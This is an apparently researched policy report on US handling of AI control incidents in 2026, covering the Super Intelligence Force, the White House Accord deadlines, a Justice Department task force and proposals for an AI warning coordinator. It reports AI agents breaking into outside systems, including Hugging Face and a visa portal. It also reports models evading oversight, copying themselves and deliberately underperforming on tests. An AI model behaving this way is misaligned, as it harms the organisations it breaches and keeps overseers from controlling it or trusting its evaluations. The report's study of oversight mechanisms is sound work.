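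A legal duty to give notice would have shortened the 29 days of delay after 12 August. A 72-hour deadline counted from that date would have required OpenAI to give notice by 15 August, 26 days before it did. But the duty would have to cover breaches in which nobody is hurt and require the developer to notify the victim. If California had lowered its threshold in time, its 15-day rule would have required a report to the state's Office of Emergency Services by 27 August, but an official there would still have had to think of telling the Australian government.

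A known contact would have been enough to prevent the last nine days of delay. Australia already had a national cyber coordinator, but OpenAI wrote to a mailbox for the public. A published emergency address for AI developers, with someone on duty at weekends, would cost little. The lead agency would also need a rule that agencies pass on unconfirmed warnings, or each office could again delay the news while checking it.

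The visa delay is harder to divide into time before and after discovery, because Anthropic has not published the date on which it found the applications. The false tip in Philadelphia is a better comparison with the Australian incident. Under a strict 72-hour rule, the police would have been notified six days sooner and Services Australia 26 days sooner. If the developers had detected the incidents on the day they happened, notice could have come 72 days sooner in Philadelphia and up to 54 days sooner in Australia.

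## The White House Super Intelligence Force

The United States came closest to naming a lead agency for advanced AI on 4 October 2026, when President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the head of the country's intelligence agencies, chairs the Force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its leaders run agencies that can sue AI companies or buy their products, but the Force has no legal powers of its own and may close in February 2027. In its first two months, it told developers to report incidents immediately, started work on a reporting system, and set dates for voluntary promises that six companies had made in September.

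### A social media post and a charter

Trump announced the Force on Truth Social, his social media platform. He had mentioned plans for an AI task force a month earlier, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, but the announcement still surprised Congress and Silicon Valley. Four people from the technology sector told POLITICO that the industry had received no general notice, according to *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"* by the Croatian broadcaster N1.

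The Force is based on the president's announcement and a charter. It adopted the charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The executive order Trump signed on 29 September did not create the Force. *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (STL.News, 2026) explains that the order deals only with the terms federal agencies use.

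A president can make his own officials coordinate without a new law, but he cannot give them new powers over private companies by announcing a task force. Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was a more formal step that gave named officials 60 days to act on the secure deployment of frontier models. Even so, it set no formal requirements for developers, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). The Force itself can only bring parties together, and any power to issue directives belongs to the agencies its leaders run.

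### Who belongs to the Force and who has met it

| Position | Who | Known task or contact |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence | Runs the working group on the White House Accord |
| Vice chair | Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer | Builds the incident reporting system |
| Vice chair | Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Heads an agency that enforces consumer law |
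| Vice chair | Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management | Has publicly discussed outside audits of developers |
| Other members | Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and officials from agencies including the NSA and the health department | Take part as members |
| Advisers | Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist | Rice advises on national security and Sacks on technology |
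| Companies | The six that signed the Accord | Met administration officials on 3 December |
| Groups named for engagement | Consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure providers | Unclear whether any has met the Force |

The list of members combines N1's account of the charter with Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The division of work comes from Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Clayton was originally going to run the Accord group with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, but Clayton has held both of their posts since he became acting cyber director in November.

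All four leaders went to law school, and none of the careers Mint describes includes AI research. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, during Trump's first term. Ferguson was Virginia's solicitor general. Michael was chief business officer at Uber, and Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. They are well placed to negotiate with companies, but they will need the government's technical staff to judge whether a developer's account of an incident is plausible.

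Trump's post lists several kinds of affected party but gives them no seats on the Force. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force will "reach out" to them, which could mean anything from a single phone call to a regular forum. The list does not name civil-liberties groups, though they could count as public interest groups. The charter requires the Force to pay particular attention to potential threats to civil liberties, so these groups have an obvious reason to seek a meeting.

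Infrastructure providers have a strong claim too. The charter covers energy, transport, financial services, agriculture and emergency services, and singles out biological threats and the water supply. A water company could tell the Force which systems it can disconnect without cutting off its customers, something neither a developer nor an intelligence official is likely to know.

### The demand for immediate notice

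The Force acted before it had a charter. After Anthropic disclosed that a test model had filed visa applications with the State Department, the Force told AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over developers. The Force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notice, inadequate repairs or "a failure to take responsibility".

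According to MeriTalk, Clayton said on television on 17 October that the Force had immediately told Anthropic to help the organisations concerned, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. This instruction covers the victims' computers, whereas the incident practices that three federal agencies published on 16 October mostly concern what a developer does to its own models and controls. Anthropic's help could speed up repairs, but some victims will not want the company whose agent broke in to work on their systems, and they should be able to refuse.

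The government gave developers two different messages. On 9 October the Force told them that notice was "not optional". A week later, the agencies' practices made it voluntary to report a control incident to the government, unless another law required a report. Clayton said on 17 October that the Force was still considering compulsory reporting, which means its demand had not created a legal duty. A cautious company would probably report anyway, because it cannot be sure how the White House would react if it didn't, but a company that expects to get away with silence has less reason to report.

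It is too early to know whether the demand changed anyone's behaviour. Anthropic told American officials about the visa applications before the Force issued the demand, and OpenAI was already notifying organisations as part of its own search. A better test will come when a developer finds an incident that nobody outside the company has noticed.

### The reporting system

The demand covers the first days after an incident. For the following months, the Force assigned Michael to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). The Force must also review how developers notify the government now, and may recommend that the law require notification.

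A system that accepts reports only of completed break-ins would have missed the warning signs that OpenAI saw in May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. In the Australian breach, a report to Washington would have helped Services Australia only if somebody in Washington had passed it on. Michael's system is for warning the American government, and it is unclear whether he also intends it to warn affected parties, at home or abroad.

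Michael's other job, at the Pentagon, could affect what companies tell him. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A supplier that reports a failure to the Pentagon risks losing its business to a competitor. But the Pentagon already has staff and secure channels for dealing with these companies, and it can write a duty to report into their contracts.

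A developer may already have to notify four agencies of a single incident. Michael's system could add a fifth report, and the developer's staff would then spend more of the first day on paperwork. The system will save time in an emergency if it instead accepts one report and sends it to all four agencies.

### The report due in February

The Force has 120 days to advise Trump on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what role the federal government should play. The deadline is 12 February 2027 if counted from the adoption of the charter on 15 October, though it would be 1 February if counted from Trump's announcement. Its report should cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation.

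At its first meeting, the Force asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a separate report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". This gives the Force's leaders some of the scientific advice they lack. The three subjects don't include civil liberties, so the Force will need to find that expertise elsewhere.

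After 120 days, Wiles can extend the Force or transfer its functions to another agency. Her decision matters most for the reporting system, which has to keep running after the recommendations are finished. CAISSI could analyse reports, and CISA has experience warning companies, but both are short of people and money. Transferring the work without staff or money would change little except where developers send their reports.

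The reported parts of the charter have the Force recommend how the government and companies should prepare for and respond to incidents, but do not put it in charge of a live one. They make developers ultimately responsible for the risks their models amplify, and leave the government to understand those risks and enforce the law. If an AI agent broke into a power company, Presidential Policy Directive 41 would still divide the federal response among three agencies, and Clayton's office would lead only on intelligence.

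### What six companies promised

Clayton said that the Force's approach builds on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump published on 29 September after meeting industry executives. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The White House's account of the December meeting lists SpaceX instead of xAI, both of which Elon Musk runs.

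*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the Accord as a four-point plan that keeps the United States on a "self-regulatory framework". According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies promise to monitor their own models through internal controls, submit to independent audits and have their boards oversee the work. The promises are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding".

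The design resembles how large companies check their financial accounts. Managers set up controls, an outside auditor tests them, and independent directors hear what the auditor found. Clayton knows this system from the SEC, and he has pointed to risk management there and at the Federal Reserve as models for AI. According to MeriTalk, Kupor has described a similar system in which auditors report to company boards and officials can check the results. He said "We're not just going to sit around" waiting for companies to vouch for themselves.

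The Accord lacks some of the safeguards that financial auditing has. Financial auditors work to detailed standards, the law limits their other business with the companies they audit, and a regulator can punish both auditor and company for false statements. AI has no equivalent standards, and the Accord does not create a regulator. Each developer will choose and pay its own auditor, so an auditor who finds too many problems may worry about losing the work.

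Amazon and Microsoft are the most noticeable absentees from the list of signatories. Jeff Bezos and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, both attended the September meeting, according to RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026). Microsoft has signed the European code of practice and lets the American standards centre test its models, so its absence does not show that it rejects outside checks in general. Both companies also rent out the computers on which many other organisations run AI models, so in an incident they may have records that the developer does not.

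All six signatories are American. Foreign developers such as China's Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, and Europe's Mistral have made no commitments to the White House, but their models can still do damage in the United States.

### The milestones of 3 December

The Accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. On 3 December, 65 days later, administration officials met representatives of all six companies and set four deadlines. CNA quotes much of the White House statement.

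| Milestone | Deadline | Verb in CNA's account | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | "Agreed" | When the auditor must finish |
| Announce a process for introducing internal controls | 31 December 2026 | "Agreed" | When the controls must work |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | "Committed" | How strict the standards must be |
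| Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "Will aim to" | What happens if it does not meet |

"Committed" is the strongest of these verbs, and "will aim to" is the weakest. A company with no internal standards by January will have broken its word, while one whose board committee fails to meet that month can say that it tried. "Agreed" falls somewhere between them, but it is CNA's word, and the other two come from the White House statement. News outlets do not use the verbs consistently. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, says the companies "committed" to hiring the auditor too.

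None of the three verbs makes a milestone legally binding, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the Accord has no clear penalties for missing one. The dates still help outsiders see who has kept a promise. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement".

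Most of the milestones measure preparation. For example, a company that hires an auditor on 30 December and asks for a report the following autumn meets the milestone, while one that hires an auditor on 5 January and receives the report in March misses it, even though its models are checked earlier. The board committees are also due to meet no more than a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor, so they will probably see audit plans but few results.

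The controls are supposed to monitor models around "critical areas" and stop them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. But nobody has fully defined those areas, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report based on Semafor's. A power grid would surely count, but the Medicare statistics portal that OpenAI's agent entered might not, nor might a police tip line. If each company chooses its own list, an auditor could approve six sets of controls that each cover different areas.

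Faisal also reports that the companies and the Force will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, although CNA's account of the statement does not mention this. A single channel would be convenient for discussing audit standards, and the Forum could bring in Microsoft, one of the absentees, which helped to found it. But it would be a poor route for incident reports, because a developer is unlikely to describe its worst failure to a group that its competitors run, and the reports would take longer to arrive.

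### Powers that the Force could borrow

The Force cannot fine a company that misses a milestone or hides an incident. It would have to persuade someone with the necessary power to act.

| Lever | Who controls it | Possible use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer law | FTC | Sue over unfair or deceptive conduct | A first offence often leads to an order with no fine |
| Liability | Injured parties, states and courts | Make a developer pay for harm | It works only after the harm, and slowly |
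| Procurement | The Pentagon and other federal buyers | Require safeguards and reports in contracts | It binds only suppliers |
| Export controls | Commerce Department | Restrict foreign access to a model | It can also shut out allied governments |
| Criminal law | Justice Department | Prosecute theft, fraud or hacking | It often requires proof of intent |

Ferguson's agency, the FTC, gives the Force its most direct route. If a company falsely tells the public that it has hired an independent auditor, the FTC could argue that the company has deceived its customers. The wording of a company's promise matters, because it is easier to show that a company broke a commitment to do something than that it never really aimed to do it. The FTC would still have to persuade a court that the promise mattered to the people who used the product.

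Kupor points to existing product-liability and corporate-responsibility laws, and Clayton has said, "If your product does that, you are responsible." Liability may be harder to establish in court. California's suit against OpenAI relies on state law, partly because the main federal hacking law requires intent. A victim must also know that an AI agent caused the damage, and may learn this only from the developer.

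The government can act faster as a customer. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. A similar order could require suppliers to report control incidents within 72 hours and warn the organisations affected. It would cover the eight companies with agreements for classified networks. But threatening to stop using a model becomes harder as the armed forces grow more dependent on it.

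Export controls are the only one of these levers that has forced a leading American developer to withdraw a model. The controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable were meant to reduce one risk, but they also delayed European government safety tests of Mythos. N1 names the Pentagon, the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FTC as partners for the Force's recommendations, but not the Commerce Department. Leaving Commerce out of planning for AI emergencies would be odd, because it has the quickest way to restrict a model.

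### The Justice Department's own task force

The Justice Department has a Super Intelligence Task Force of its own. A memorandum of 13 October established it, and the department announced it on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's commentary, sets out its six functions:

- organise the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI
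- prevent investigations from interfering with one another
- recommend priorities for enforcement
- act as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force
- take over the work of an earlier AI task force from January 2026 and coordinate the department's own civil lawsuits
- write guidance on prosecutions and on judging companies' compliance measures, and advise on new laws

Its co-chairs are the associate attorney general and an associate deputy attorney general. The FBI and the department's National Security Division have representatives on it.

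The department's main concern is misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that commit fraud or other crimes. This focus suits cases where spies steal a model or a gang uses one to rob a bank. It is less suited to cases where an agent breaks into a network without instructions, because prosecutors may not find anyone who intended the crime. The guidance on compliance could be more useful in such cases. If prosecutors are more lenient with companies that have good controls, developers will have a practical reason to do the work they promised in the Accord.

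At the task force's request, prosecutors should tell it when they want to open an AI investigation and again before they seek charges or settle a case. The memorandum does not appear to require the task force's approval. Bracewell's lawyers, writing in the National Law Review, still expect the added notice to slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another place to argue their case. But it also makes two offices less likely to question the same engineers or to demand, on different terms, that a developer preserve and hand over the same computers.

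It is unclear whether the task force will tell the Super Intelligence Force about open investigations. If it does, White House officials could learn of a case against a company while they are negotiating with that company over the Accord. If it does not, Michael might praise a developer for its openness while prosecutors are seeking charges against it. The two bodies need a rule on this before the first such case, preferably one that keeps the White House out of decisions about whom to prosecute.

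### A lead beside the president

The Force's position gives it an advantage over CAISSI and CISA. Federal agencies can ignore a technical centre, and the leads under Directive 41 cannot overrule one another, but Wiles can call a Cabinet member and settle a dispute the same day. The government's decision about Mythos already depended on presidential advisers and Cabinet members. A task force that includes them can at least put them in the same meeting and give companies one set of instructions.

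The results so far give this argument some support. The Force made a public demand within days of its creation and persuaded six competitors to accept common dates. CAISSI could have invited the same companies, but they seem unlikely to have agreed to its deadlines because it has no permanent director and no enforcement powers.

Senior officials can also get in the way. During the Gulf oil spill, Cabinet members joined the calls of an experienced federal team, which then spent most of its time briefing them. Vance and Hegseth have many other duties, so in an emergency the Force would need a deputy with technical knowledge who can make decisions while its leaders are travelling or testifying to Congress.

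A more serious problem is that the Force's two goals can conflict. Trump told it to ensure that America continues to lead the world in AI and to protect the interests of Americans. Clayton argues that these goals support each other. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would make it easier to deal with the dangers. This argument is reasonable when the danger is a foreign rival with a stronger model, but it doesn't help when an American developer cannot control its own model, because the safest response may then be to stop using the model and fall behind for a while.

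Kupor does not favour a broad slowdown because he thinks other countries would continue. None of the Force's leaders has the specific job of arguing for a pause when one is needed. Similarly, in India, the ministry that promotes AI also leads on governing it. The December statement is a small example of the difficulty. Officials and companies together repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to encryption. That view may well be correct, but it would be more credible from a body that does not also promote the companies' success.

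Clayton's main job creates a separate difficulty, because intelligence agencies collect secrets and some exploit weaknesses in other people's computers to do so. A developer that reports a new way for agents to get through a common security system wants every affected company to fix the weakness. The NSA, a member of the Force, might see a reason to keep it secret. Foreign customers may also dislike an American developer sending details of incidents on their networks to the head of American intelligence. Clayton's experience at the SEC makes him better suited to public work than most intelligence chiefs, but his successor may lack that experience. A civilian office could receive the reports and pass on to the intelligence agencies only what they need.

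Democrats in Congress have focused on the lack of legislation behind the Force. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would protect anyone or was a public-relations exercise. The record partly supports them. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg, and its demands and milestones were still unenforceable by early December. Clayton says that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", but the Force currently has to rely on another agency's powers for enforcement.

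The Force might still recommend a legal duty to report, and a well-drafted recommendation from Trump's own officials would have a better chance in a Republican Congress than one from his opponents. Its short term could help by forcing it to finish its work. But the Force expires on 12 February, when an auditor hired on 31 December would have been at work for only 43 days. Unless Wiles extends it or names a successor, there may be nobody in the White House to read the first audits.

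## Proposals for an AI warning and emergency coordinator

The Super Intelligence Force began planning its reporting system in October 2026, but researchers had been publishing designs for one since 2024. In most of them, a central office receives reports about dangerous AI systems and passes them to agencies that already deal with the danger in question, such as health officials for a pathogen. The designs are less detailed about who could make a developer stop. None has been put into practice, and nobody has tested the thresholds they propose.

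### Finders, a coordinator and defenders

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, drew up a detailed early design after interviewing 66 experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks. They adapted it from cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. Their design covers dual-use capabilities, which are AI abilities strong enough to threaten security, the economy or public health. Examples are helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding software flaws to attack on a large scale, and evading human control.

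A finder is whoever discovers the capability, such as the developer's own testers, an evaluator the developer has hired, an independent researcher or a government laboratory. The coordinator is an office that collects, sorts and forwards the reports. Defenders are those who can reduce the harm, including government agencies, developers, cloud companies and firms that make DNA to order. The aim is to give defenders time to prepare while hostile groups do not know about the capability or cannot get a model that has it.

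O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to require developers to report by set deadlines, with penalties for missing or false reports. The coordinator would lead only on information. The president or Congress would name an agency in advance to lead action on each kind of danger, and that agency would run a working group of other defenders.

| Danger | Proposed lead agency |
|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Department of Homeland Security |
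| Biological weapons | Department of Health and Human Services |
| Cyber attacks | CISA |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | National Nuclear Security Administration |
| Deception and political manipulation | CISA |
| AI systems that act autonomously | A team inside the coordinator's office |

The last row is the weakest because no existing agency has experience with AI systems that escape control. The coordinator would have to handle those reports itself while still sorting all the others. Most of the control incidents in 2026 were of this kind.

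The coordinator would sort reports with a scale like the one CISA uses for software flaws, which indicates whether officials should track a problem, attend to it or act at once. O'Brien and colleagues want everyone to agree beforehand on what the labels mean, because one official might call a capability "high" risk if it could cause 10 deaths and another only if it could cause 1,000. Reports of a threat that could kill hundreds of people would go to the president and the National Security Council.

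The proposal lists four possible homes for the coordinator but does not choose one. CISA's advantage was its experience sharing warnings with companies. The AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) had technical experts, and companies could report to it without fear of punishment because it had no power to penalize them. Both look less suitable now, after staff cuts at CISA and leadership changes at the institute. The proposed office would cost about $8 million a year, including $6 million for 15 staff, while CAISI's entire budget is $10 million.

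### One biological report from receipt to follow-up

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the design with an imaginary AI tool for biological design. Each version has been better than the last at producing plausible designs for dangerous viruses. University researchers testing a new version before its release find that it could speed up the development of a biological weapon. Forecasts suggest that defenders have 6 to 12 months before many more people could have a similar tool.

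The researchers tell the company, which tells the coordinator if the law requires it to. If there is no such law and the company stays silent, the researchers can tell the coordinator themselves through a whistleblower channel.

The coordinator checks that the danger is biological and sends the report to the lead agency for biological threats. In the example, the lead is the Department of Defense or the Department of Health and Human Services, although the draft's list of working groups includes only the health department. In a real case, this small inconsistency might lead each department to wait for the other to start.

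The lead then has the finding tested in a military biological laboratory. It also brings in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the National Institutes of Health and offices in the State Department and Homeland Security that work against weapons of mass destruction. Together they assess what the tool could produce and where the country's defences are weak.

Over the following months, the lead may ask the developer to restrict the tool to people at recognised institutions who have a good reason to use it. DNA suppliers currently screen orders mainly by comparing them with known dangerous sequences, which might miss a new design. Agencies and researchers would therefore help them develop better methods. The government could also push for each design to carry a signed certificate recording what the user asked the tool to make. In the long term, the lead would keep monitoring this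 and similar tools, and government scientists would try using the tool to develop vaccines.

The plan covers all three stages, but it depends heavily on the developer's consent. The lead can "request" limits on access, and none of the paper's seven recommendations would create a new power to stop a developer's work. If the developer refused and published the tool for anyone to download, the government could not withdraw it. Better DNA screening would still help, because it works whichever tool a would-be attacker uses.

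### A warning system for developers' internal models

The 2024 design deals with one report at a time. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adds a second layer to detect risks building up at several developers at once, much as bank regulators learned to do after the 2008 financial crisis. The system covers the models that developers use for their own research, testing and production. These are often more capable than the models on sale, and fewer rules apply to them. This scope looks sound, because OpenAI's agents were in a test when they broke into Hugging Face.

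The first layer keeps the finders, coordinator and defenders but widens what they report:

- dangerous capabilities, as in the 2024 design
- signs that a model is avoiding oversight, gathering resources or copying itself elsewhere
- security failures, such as theft of a model
- hidden flaws in a model's goals or training

OpenAI's discovery in May 2026 that models in testing had reached the internet would probably have belonged in the second category.

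Each jurisdiction would have its own coordinator. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, would receive incident reports and CAISI would evaluate them. The AI Office would coordinate in the EU and the AI Security Institute in Britain. Mehta presents the American arrangement as a hypothesis, since neither body has a mandate to collect incident reports or enforce a duty to report. The coordinators would also start with very different powers, since the European office can already compel answers while the British institute depends on cooperation.

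### How the proposed triggers work

The second layer gives each model three scores, and worse scores bring stricter controls. The first estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

*compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach*

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train the model. Autonomy and reach are each rated from 0 to 1, with 1 being the most autonomous or most widely connected system in the industry. The second score counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, giving more weight to independent testers and those with fuller access. The third, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

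Mehta works through an imaginary research agent that about 400 people use inside one company. The thresholds in the table are illustrative.

| Score | Imaginary agent | Proposed threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute at risk | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ or more | Strictest tier |
| Weighted testing hours | 588 | At least 1,000 | Too little testing |
| Consistency of safe behaviour | 0.62 | At least 0.75 | Too unreliable |

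The agent's training compute is 3 × 10²⁶, and the best estimates of its autonomy and reach are 0.70 and 0.15. Multiplying the three numbers gives a compute at risk of 3.15 × 10²⁵, which is below the strictest tier. But the company has disclosed only some of the tools the agent can use, so the coordinator uses the upper ends of the likely ranges, 0.85 and 0.25, which put the agent in the strictest tier. To get a lower score, a company would have to disclose more.

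The testing score works similarly. Testers have spent 1,680 hours on the agent. The company's own team did 1,200 of them, which count as only 360 because the team is not independent. Hired outsiders spent 400 hours, which count as 196. A public safety institute spent 80 hours with limited access, which count as 32. The institute would need another 1,030 hours to close the gap at that level of access, but only 412 with full access. The formula therefore gives companies a reason to grant public testers more access.

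Because of these scores, the company would have to isolate the agent from most networks, stop it from changing software that other systems use, and wait to add users or tools until independent testers had examined it.

Some triggers would apply across the industry. The coordinator would raise an alarm if the same method of defeating safeguards worked on models from two developers within a reporting period, or if several developers passed a danger threshold at about the same time. It would also track an index of how fast the most powerful models' compute at risk was growing. When the index rose quickly, the coordinator would have to explain publicly whether it was tightening controls. It could relax them when growth slowed, which Mehta thinks would help the system survive a change of government.

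This index scores autonomy and reach relative to the industry's leaders, so if every developer's agents became twice as autonomous, their autonomy scores would stay the same. The index would therefore miss the kind of shared build-up it is meant to detect. Mehta supplements it with results from standard tests of AI agents, which might reveal the change, but measuring autonomy on a fixed scale would be simpler.

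Developers could also improve their scores without making their models safer, as banks did when they chose favourable assumptions for their own risk calculations. Mehta proposes standard tables for assigning scores, outside audits, and publication of both the company's score and the standard one.

Mehta also raises a harder objection, that precise-looking numbers could create false confidence. The reply is that a pilot would calibrate the scores and could prove them wrong. That is a fair defence of a pilot, but it also means no law should rely on the scores until the pilot has produced results.

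### From voluntary pilot to statute

When President Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order in January 2025, he removed one of the legal routes that O'Brien and colleagues had considered for compulsory reporting. Mehta therefore proposes starting with a voluntary pilot, which agencies could run under their existing powers to convene companies and write standards. They would first ask developers and others whether the proposed roles are workable. They would then run exercises that simulate, for example, an insider stealing a model, and measure how long the coordinator takes to sort the report and how many developers adopt the fix. Legislators could later write the parts that worked into law.

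The pilot would show whether the forms and working groups work, but less about reluctant companies, since the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. Mehta assumes that the major developers will comply and leaves those that refuse for later research.

### Exchanging response plans before a crisis

Even with a good report, a coordinator needs to know what everyone else plans to do. Suppose an AI agent is loose on rented computers. The developer plans to watch it for an hour to learn where it has been, while the cloud company plans to shut the computers down immediately. Either plan might be sensible, but if nobody has compared them, the cloud company could destroy evidence the developer needs.

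*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry to find such conflicts early. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an "if this, then that" plan for the scenarios, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and clashes between the plans. It could publish the scenarios but show the plans only to those who needed them.

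Governments could discourage empty promises by making it easier for companies with good plans to win government contracts or use public computing resources. Companies could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. The minimum version would need some scenarios, a few willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular tabletop exercises.

Mengesha supports the idea with experiments on climate change, in which people contributed less to preventing a disaster when they did not know how close it was. This evidence is only indirect, because the players were uncertain about where the danger lay, whereas a registry would mainly tell its members how others would react. Nuclear safety is a closer precedent. Countries already share a scale for classifying nuclear incidents, so they do not have to agree on terms during an emergency.

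Companies might still file impressive plans they cannot carry out, and officials might mistake a full registry for real preparation. Mengesha acknowledges both risks and recommends regular reviews of the registry. Mengesha answers the objection that the registry cannot work without enforcement by arguing that an imperfect system soon is better than a perfect one later, because institutions need time to learn. This argument is convincing if participants rehearse their plans together. Without rehearsals, the cloud company and the developer might file conflicting plans that nobody reads until an agent escapes.

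### Authority, drills and later investigations

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US government would cope with three hypothetical emergencies: a loss of control over AI, the theft of a powerful model by a foreign state, and an openly released model that helps people make biological weapons. Wasil, Smith and colleagues thought a warning could fail even after reaching the government. A junior official might not know whom to tell, or a senior one might not understand why an AI system that speeds up AI research was a security problem.

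One proposal is for a permanent AI emergency office, modelled on the White House's pandemic preparedness office. It would forecast dangerous capabilities, write response plans and alert the president in a crisis. The plans would specify what triggers them, which agency does what, and whom to call at each developer and cloud company. Officials would interview researchers at the three to five leading developers about once a month, and inspectors would work inside companies, as they do at nuclear plants. An interviewer might have heard about the warning signs at OpenAI before anyone filed a report.

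In the first 48 hours of the loss-of-control scenario, the government must halt development of the dangerous system, secure the files that contain the model, and bring AI and security experts together. Any agency could convene the experts, but halting a company's work requires legal authority, which Presidential Policy Directive 41 does not give to any of its three leads. Finding a suitable law could take most of the 48 hours, so the emergency plan should name the law and the official who can use it. If no existing law fits, Congress needs to know before an emergency occurs.

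Wasil and colleagues also want regular drills, which would be a cheap way to find such gaps. The Coast Guard's rehearsal before the Gulf oil spill left out the local officials who later caused much of the friction. An AI drill should include the developer, the agencies, and a hospital or water company that has to decide whether to disconnect a system.

GovAI notes that EU rules do not require an independent investigation into the cause of an emergency, or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. Another company could therefore repeat the same mistake. GovAI proposes extending compulsory reporting to incidents during training, testing and internal use, and sharing the lessons with other developers.

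GovAI also wants governments to pilot safe harbours, which give a company some legal protection for reporting early and candidly. Promising lower regulatory fines could encourage honesty, but a shield against all lawsuits would prevent victims from suing for compensation. A pilot could begin by lowering fines while leaving victims free to sue.

### False alarms and an overloaded hub

O'Brien and colleagues expect their coordinator to receive between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, mostly from 5 to 10 companies that test their models about every three months. At the upper end, 15 staff would each handle about 67 reports a year. To keep up, the office would accept only reports of dangerous capabilities, use a standard form and automatically prioritize reports from known experts and companies.

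The priority rule could lead the coordinator to overlook a good report from a stranger. During the Gulf spill, outsiders such as John Amos estimated the flow more accurately than officials did, and a similar rule might have given their work low priority. The coordinator should at least read a sample of the low-priority reports each week.

The narrow scope would also be hard to keep. Mehta adds security failures, and GovAI adds near misses, which are probably far more common than serious incidents. Near misses are worth collecting, but an office that accepted them would need more than 15 people.

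Mengesha warns that false alarms damage trust and create pressure to relax standards, while missed warnings let harm grow unnoticed. In the 2024 proposal, specialists verify a report before the government takes major action. Verifying first is sensible for a virus design that nobody has used yet, but too slow for an AI agent already inside a company's network.

Missed warnings may be harder to prevent. Mehta cites research in which AI models deliberately did worse on tests they recognised, so tests of a dangerous model could produce a reassuring report. Several experts told O'Brien and colleagues that small improvements could add up to a serious danger without any single one triggering a warning. They suggest that the working groups eventually monitor models continuously.

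### Trade secrets, leaks and capture

Developers fear that a report will help their competitors. O’Brien and colleagues would leave a model's internal design, training data and training methods out of the report, and would exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests. Their form would still cover how much computing power the developer used and where the computers are. Knowing the location could help officials protect a dangerous model, but it would also help a thief, so the coordinator should share it only with agencies that need it.

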